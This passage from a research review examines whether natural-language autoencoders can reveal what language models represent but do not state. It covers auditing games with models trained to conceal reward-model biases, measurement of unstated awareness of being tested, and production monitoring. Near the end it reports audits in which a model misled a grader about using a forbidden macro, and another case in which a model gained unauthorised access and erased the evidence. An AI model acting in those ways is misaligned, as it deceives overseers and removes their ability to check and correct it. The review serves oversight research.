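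For activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the best version scored 62.5% on gist and 62.3% on details, compared with 45.4% and 53.1% for the strongest earlier method. The improvement came from training on the recovered texts' scores. Before that stage, the inverter did worse than several earlier methods. On clinical summaries, which were unlike its training data, AVPO also invented patients' names far less often than models trained to answer questions directly.

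The main scores may overstate how well the method works, because the same model, Qwen3-32B, supplied the reward in training and judged the results. The recovered texts also became repetitive. In 37% of outputs from the version that scored best for Llama, at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 1.5% of outputs before the scoring stage. The main comparison included activation oracles but no NLA.

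A more basic limit is that AVPO rewards recovering the input. The equivalent for the SmartVault's predictor would reward a reporter for describing the footage accurately. The reporter would make fewer things up, but it wouldn't be rewarded for mentioning a thief whom the footage didn't show.

### Identifying a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem is more fundamental than wrong names and dates. They distinguish between picking out an activation and saying what it does. In their example, one part of an explanation names words that the state responds to, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the other says that the model has chosen to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the second part would not change the score.

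If someone replaces the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score changes only to the extent that the new words change the reconstructed activation. A false account of the state's purpose can score as well as the true one if both produce similar activations.

They contrast this with an intervention. When earlier researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found a feature that seemed to represent Texas. They replaced it with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the feature had not played the role the researchers thought, this test could have shown it. Reconstruction does not test what a state does, because it never changes the state and looks at the result.

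Denamganaï proved that no reconstruction score can guarantee that readers will learn the truth, because a verbalizer and its reconstructor can give texts new meanings, as in a private code, without changing the score. The proof does not show how often this happens in training.

Denamganaï's ranking tests suggest that the gap is large in practice. A language model acting as judge made these gains, on the earlier scale from 0% (no help) to 100% (a perfect ranking):

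| Alternatives | What the judge read | Gain with Qwen | Gain with Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true account with one or two claims changed | The NLA's explanation | 12% | About 25% |
| The true account with one or two claims changed | The conversation itself | 92–100% | 92–100% |

By contrast, the gains with Qwen were 58% to 74% when the alternatives were accounts of other conversations. The explanations were good at showing which conversation an activation came from, but much worse at showing details such as whether the user had asked about trademarks or copyright.

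These claims are about the text, but Denamganaï also tested one about the model's own processing, namely whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A linear classifier could detect this from the activation, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint.

Šekrst and Geld may still understate what reconstruction can do. They stipulate that the part about softening bad news adds nothing to the score. In a real model, a plan to soften bad news might have its own direction in the activation, and naming the plan would then reduce the error. Training can therefore favour a true account of a plan, but it equally favours any false account that produces the same reconstruction.

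### Steering the model with an edited explanation

The best evidence that explanations capture more than the topic is that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could change the model's behaviour by editing them and using the result. In their first experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it", and it usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's explanation already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model began the second line.

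The researchers then did the following:

1. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation.
2. They ran the original text t and the edited text t′ through the reconstructor and took the difference, Δ = R(t′) − R(t).
3. They added this difference to the activation h at the line break, with a strength α:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

4. They let the model finish the couplet.

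With α at 0.5 or above, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier work had located the plan.

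Adding a vector with "mouse" in it might simply make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had been planning. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers would be rewarded, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector of the same kind, even though the edit did not mention producing odd numbers. However, small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers, and the behaviour did not seem reproducible through Anthropic's public service.

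Šekrst and Geld accept that words like "rabbit" and "penalty" affect the reconstruction. But they argue that the evidence came from the steering rather than the reconstruction score, because a false description that led to the same activation would have scored just as high. They also think the second experiment shows less than Anthropic suggests. The added vector may act like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised, and the model would respond to it whether the original state was a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency to give a certain answer.

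The steering vector comes from the reconstructor, which turns text into activations. A researcher could write a sentence about a rabbit without looking at the activation, change "rabbit" to "mouse", and get a similar vector. Successful steering therefore shows that the reconstructor maps the words to appropriate activations, but it is weaker evidence that the verbalizer described the plan correctly. A useful control would be to edit claims known to be false and test whether the resulting vectors steer the model just as well.

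Šekrst and Geld propose making such tests routine. Researchers would edit the part of an explanation that says what a state does. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score is not evidence for that part, and readers should treat it as unverified. If the reconstruction changes, researchers can use the difference to steer the model and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Šekrst and Geld also propose reporting the two parts of each explanation separately, along with the share of checkable claims that are false.

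This check works only if some behaviour would differ if the claim were false, and with hidden tampering there may be no such behaviour. Suppose an explanation says that the SmartVault's predictor represents a thief behind a perfect screen. Editing the explanation to say that the diamond is safe should not change the predicted footage, because the camera would show the diamond either way. The two versions could lead to different predictions of what happens if a guard moves the screen, but the breaker's hard world includes tampering that no later action would reveal.

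## Whether reconstruction training brings out knowledge a model does not state

The SmartVault's owners need a reporter for facts that the predictor represents but people cannot see. To test whether an NLA can report such facts, researchers need cases where they know, or can at least influence, what information a model has but does not state. Even then, a correct explanation is useful evidence only if it came from the activation. The verbalizer might instead have repeated what the passage makes clear or drawn on its own general knowledge.

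### Suspecting a test without saying so

Developers test models in staged scenarios and rely on the models to behave as they would in real use. A model that recognises a scenario as staged may behave differently, and its written reasoning may not mention that it noticed. In one test, Anthropic checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he is going to retire it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to, and nothing it wrote referred to a test, but the NLA's explanations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

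Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the situation in three ways that should strengthen or weaken the belief, and measured whether the explanations changed to match. For each transcript, they ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from the model's responses. If a grading model found a reference to a test in any of the 50 explanations, they counted the model in that transcript as aware of being tested. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

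The researchers first compared 16 evaluations with real conversations. Measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output. The grader also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, Claude Code. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, and the researchers treat 4% as an approximate noise floor. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the method, gives rates of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% for Claude.ai users who had opted in to training.

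The 5% threshold is very close to the noise floor, and 50 transcripts are too few to estimate that floor precisely, since a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 14% could plausibly produce 2 flags. Counting a transcript as aware because of one explanation also magnifies small errors. If errors were independent, an error in 1 of every 1,200 explanations would flag 4% of transcripts, and 1 in 500 would flag about 10%. Rates just above 5% are therefore weak evidence of awareness, but a rate of 26% is much harder to explain as random error.

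It could still be a systematic error, because many evaluations look like tests to any reader. For example, the grader counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness of being tested. GPQA is a well-known set of difficult science questions, but a model could recognize that kind of question without thinking someone is testing it, since a student might paste in the same one.

The researchers next had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice question about an unknown compound became a message from a chemist who had just made the compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the drops were within the noise. This result has the same weakness, because a verbalizer that only described the text would also mention tests less often once the prompts stopped looking like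 tests.

To steer the model, the researchers recorded how the activations differed between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched prompt that didn't, then added or subtracted this difference at every layer. On all six evaluations they tried, adding it raised measured awareness and subtracting it lowered awareness, even on two where the model never mentioned a test. Steering leaves the evaluation prompts unchanged, so they can't explain these effects. But steering presumably also changes the activations that the NLA reads, so the result mainly shows that an NLA can detect a representation of testing that researchers have added. It is weaker evidence about how often the model forms one by itself.

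The blackmail test offers a partial check, because the model sometimes stated its suspicion that it was being tested. The NLA found this suspicion less often than the model stated it. Sampling only fifty tokens from a response of thousands could explain some of the gap, but even tokens right next to the stated suspicion had explanations that did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. A score of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

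They also considered asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. They prefer the NLA because a follow-up question lets the model reconsider the whole conversation and notice things it had missed, and because a deceptive model might lie. They argue that the verbalizer may report honestly even when the model is deceptive, since training rewards it for conveying the activation. The first reason seems sound, but the second is weaker because false claims can also convey an activation, as they did in Dingeto's synthetic stories.

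### A secret that training had planted

An **auditing game** removes doubt about what the model knows, because researchers train it to have a secret and then see whether an auditor can find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose early training data included documents about an invented University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that score answers during training. Some were harmless, such as preferring recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. Later training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

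The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Depending on the run, it could talk to the model, search its training data, read NLA explanations, or use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into a small number of recurring features. To succeed, its report had to show that the model had knowledge of these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list the model's odd behaviors.

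| Training data the auditor could search | Effect of adding the NLA |
|---|---|
| None | The auditor could find the root cause, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed |
| All of it | The auditor won more often |
| Only the early data, which included the invented study | No benefit, because searching worked well by itself |

The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any of these conditions. In a typical successful audit without training data, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply, and found explanations that described this as a known reward-model bias. The NLA mostly helped the auditor connect a habit to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of individual habits the auditor found.

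The NLA's own training text never mentioned the Oxford study, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained the study. An explanation that named the study could therefore have come from the verbalizer's memory instead of the internal state it was describing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training eliciting the model's latent knowledge, which is compatible with either source. An auditor may not care where a clue came from, but the vault's owners need to know what the predictor represents about one particular scene, and a copy's general knowledge would not tell them that.

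The activation seems to have influenced what the verbalizer wrote. References to reward models were most common at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. NLAs trained on a later layer often named particular biases but didn't mention reward models, and previous research had also found a feature for reward-model bias only at the earlier layer. If the verbalizer had been drawing only on its memory, the token and layer should have made less difference. A more direct test would be to give the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and count how often it still mentioned the study.

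### Facts about an author

Bazzani and Mossing looked for knowledge that nobody had planted. They chose facts about a text that would help a model predict the next word but that a chat assistant has probably not learned to report:

- **The age group of a blogger**, from 901 posts in three groups.
- **The period of a book**, from 996 excerpts written between 1700 and 1920, in three periods.
- **The native language of an essay writer**, from 849 English essays by speakers of nine languages.

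The test used only documents that neither stated nor directly implied the answer. Qwen3-8B was asked for each fact under 32 wordings of the question, given either the document or only NLA explanations of activations from a few places in it. It was more accurate with the explanations under almost every wording.

This experiment is closer to the original problem than the others, because the true answers are on record and the model does worse when asked directly. The same model also answers in both conditions, so the improvement can't come from using a more capable reader. Some of it might come from extra computation, though. Qwen received 8 explanations of each activation, or 40 for an essay with 5 activations. A useful control would let Qwen write 40 comments on the essay before answering.

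The warm start may also explain part of the result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the summaries the verbalizer first learned from, and as a stronger model than Qwen, it might have mentioned a book's period in them. The verbalizer would then have learned from Claude to state the period, although that information would still have to be in Qwen's activations. Reconstruction training did contribute, since scores on every evaluation rose sharply in its first 100 steps.

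More importantly, these facts are hidden only from Qwen. Claude Opus 4.8 inferred them from the text much more accurately than Qwen did. In the SmartVault, this would be like a clue in the footage that the guards overlook but a better-trained observer would notice. The experiment does not include a fact that leaves no trace in the text, as the thief behind a perfect screen leaves none in the footage.

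### Ruling out the text and the verbalizer's own knowledge

**Text inversion** means that a verbalizer reproduces the input instead of describing what the model computed from it. A verbalizer that does this can score well on tests that seem to measure insight. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five tests they used to show that explanations become more informative. Those tests are useful for comparing one NLA with another, but they can't show that an explanation adds information beyond the passage.

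Bazzani and Mossing measured copying directly and found that explanations from their standard NLA reproduced an average of 2.8 consecutive tokens from the source text. When they gave the verbalizer activations from 12 neighbouring tokens, the average rose to 11.2, so the verbalizer was quoting nearly the whole 12-token stretch. Scores on most of their other tests stayed about the same, which suggests that the quotations had not yet displaced much useful information.

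One check for text inversion is to compare the tool with a reader who has the same text. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a LessWrong post, does this for activation oracles. An oracle did better than a language model that read the same tokens, both at predicting the next tokens in a model's written reasoning (F1 scores of 0.38 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect) and at predicting the previous ones (0.45 and 0.20). The post also reports that the oracle did little better than chance at predicting which of two answers the model was about to give.

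The same researchers tested oracles on Chinese models that lie about politically sensitive topics. The oracle was itself a version of Qwen and already knew the censored facts, so a correct answer did not show that it had read them from the activations. It answered more readily when it was given no activations at all. The same check is easy to run on an NLA. If a claim still appears when the verbalizer gets no activation, or one from an unrelated text, then the original activation was not needed to produce it.

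An even better test looks for information that neither the text nor the verbalizer contains. Bazzani and Mossing used 20 versions of Qwen3-8B that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word. Their verbalizer started from ordinary Qwen3-8B, which had not learned the secrets. It described a single activation at the start of the assistant's turn, and Opus 4.8 then had three guesses at the word. In a related test, they added one of 57 concepts to Qwen's activations while it processed unrelated documents, and checked whether the verbalizer's explanations mentioned the concept.

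Success in these tests is good evidence that a verbalizer can read activations, and scores on both tests kept improving for most of reconstruction training. But the information they test for is artificial and may be unusually easy to detect. A word trained into a model, or a concept strong enough to change what the model writes, could be much easier to detect than a conclusion the model reaches in passing.

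Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, removes the learned reconstructor. Feng trains a model to write passages that, when given to the target, produce activations pointing in the same direction as the one under study. Anyone can check a passage by running the target on it, so there is no learned reconstructor that could develop a private code with the writer. On Qwen3.6-27B, this method reproduced new activations better than an NLA did and identified the concepts behind steering vectors about as well.

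The objective does not discourage text inversion, because the original passage would get a perfect score. The output is also an example rather than a claim. Given a passage about a screen in front of a camera, the vault's owners would have to work out whether it matched the predictor's state because of the screen, the camera or something else in the scene.

### When reconstruction improves and useful information disappears

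If reconstruction were a good substitute for usefulness, more training should make explanations more revealing. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs for 500 steps and found that this holds only early on. After the first 100 steps, their tests diverged:

| What the explanation should reveal | Score after the first 100 steps |
|---|---|
| A secret word | Kept rising for most of training |
| A concept added to the activations | Kept rising for most of training |
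| The period in which someone wrote a book | Fell |
| A method for solving a mathematics problem | Fell |
| The age group of a blogger | Stayed roughly flat |
| Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | Stayed roughly flat |

Reconstruction improved throughout. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that two scores fell because the information, though present in the activations, did not help reconstruction enough. For example, training might have replaced a book's period with another quoted phrase that reduced the error more.

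Flat scores may instead be flat because Qwen's activations contain little more of the information. Even Opus 4.8 was much worse at inferring a blogger's age than a book's period. The scores that kept rising suggest that verbalizers had not yet learned to report everything the reward already favours.

In the mathematics test, Qwen had to answer 4,913 problems without writing any working, and a judge checked whether at least one of five explanations named a plausible method, such as Vieta's formula. The results need some caution because a plausible method is not necessarily the one the model used, and a verbalizer that recognised the type of problem could guess it. The NLAs released for open models may sometimes reveal the steps of an unwritten calculation, but not reliably.

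Developers could stop training when scores on such tests are highest. But scores on different tests peak at different times, and developers can't build a test for the fact they most want to know unless they already know it in some cases.

The short final phase, in which a judge rewarded accurate claims, caused less damage of this kind. The verbalizer lost sensitivity to added concepts, but no other score clearly fell, and a judge's vagueness rating for the explanations rose only slightly, from 3.2 to 3.6. It remains open whether a verbalizer that learns to be accurate about the text also becomes more accurate about hidden knowledge, which is the same question of generalisation that ELK began with.

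### Explaining why a model did something

Auditors often want to know what caused a model's behaviour, and the model may not state this either. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called **CHIVE** to build a large set of such cases. An AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's replies, mostly to real users' prompts, then edits the prompt and measures whether the behaviour changes.

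In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min", in 26 of 30 replies. After the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30, so the misleading names seem to have been the cause.

The researchers then asked Opus 4.8 to predict whether particular edits would change a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. Opus always saw the conversation, and in some runs it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. The researchers scored it by how often it rated a true claim above a false one. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, its score fell by 0.012 with the NLA and by 0.005 with each of the other tools, all within the margin of error. It made no difference when the researchers allowed more calls, covered more tokens or used predictors from OpenAI and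 Google, or when Claude Fable 5 ran an automated search for better prompts and settings for a night.

The tools sometimes improved the predictor's answers, but in other cases they misled it or missed the relevant information. NLA explanations almost always mentioned both the feature that the edit targeted and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

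Karvonen and colleagues consider it possible that no single activation contains the fact that a name caused a mistake. Bazzani and Mossing offer this as a reason why results on their test about misleading hints did not improve. Denamganaï's result with hints counts against this explanation in at least one setting, because the activation contained the cause but the verbalizer left it out.

CHIVE also suggests why NLAs do better in auditing games. Narrow training to plant a secret often leaves a concept active that isn't in the prompt, so the auditor can look for concepts that don't belong there. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, which the auditor can already read. Hidden tampering is more like the planted secret in this respect, because the footage wouldn't show a thief behind the screen. But the tampering may be much harder to detect than a secret that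 a model learned from thousands of training examples.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see NLAs largely as a source of hypotheses for other methods to test. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The NLA explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They later found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language.

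Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model could have guessed the causes without an NLA. They described four behaviours from the NLA paper to older Claude models, whose training data ended before the paper was published, and asked for the five most likely causes of each. They repeated this ten times for each behaviour. The last two columns give the number of times the NLA's hypothesis was among the first three guesses.

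| Behaviour | Cause suggested by the NLA | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in Russian to an English prompt | Mismatched training examples | 10 | 6 |
| Ignoring a calculator's wrong result | The model had already worked out the answer | 10 | 10 |
| Completing a rhyming couplet | The model had planned the rhyme in advance | 8 | 10 |
| Repeating a wrong answer despite correct working | The model had memorised a wrong answer | 10 | 10 |

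The researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guesses easier. An auditor given five guesses, one of them correct, also still has to work out which to believe. An NLA might help with that choice, but CHIVE tested a similar choice and found no benefit. The strongest remaining case for using NLAs to generate hypotheses is scanning many transcripts when nobody yet knows what to look for.

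### Use in audits and monitoring

Anthropic uses these tools despite their limits, partly because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a growing concern that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

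Pre-release audits using NLAs have found apparent cases of unstated reasoning. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added a variable declaring that it had not. The NLA explanations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, which the model's output never mentioned. Bazzani and Mossing recount another case, in which an early version of the same model gained access it was not supposed to have and then removed the evidence. The explanations described the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. Anyone reading these transcripts would find the actions suspicious, so the NLA mainly added a motive, which is the hardest part to verify.

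A monitor also has to detect dishonesty without anyone pointing to the suspicious passage. Bazzani and Mossing built a test for this from 62 clerical tasks that Qwen3-8B could not complete because necessary information was missing. They kept the cases in which the model reliably made up a value without disclosing it. Some explanations of the invented value contained phrases such as "mock license records", and the false-positive rate on honest transcripts was about 1%. Averaging neighbouring activations helped until the window became longer than the invented passage. But the results varied too much between training runs to compare different NLAs with this test.

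Lindsey writes that the interpretability team now focuses on work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misalignment that models do not state. Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. When such a monitor raises an alarm, people can investigate it in other ways, as they did when they searched the training data behind the Russian replies. They learn much less when there is no alarm, because the monitor may have missed something. On the blackmail test, an NLA missed suspicions that the model had written down a few tokens away.
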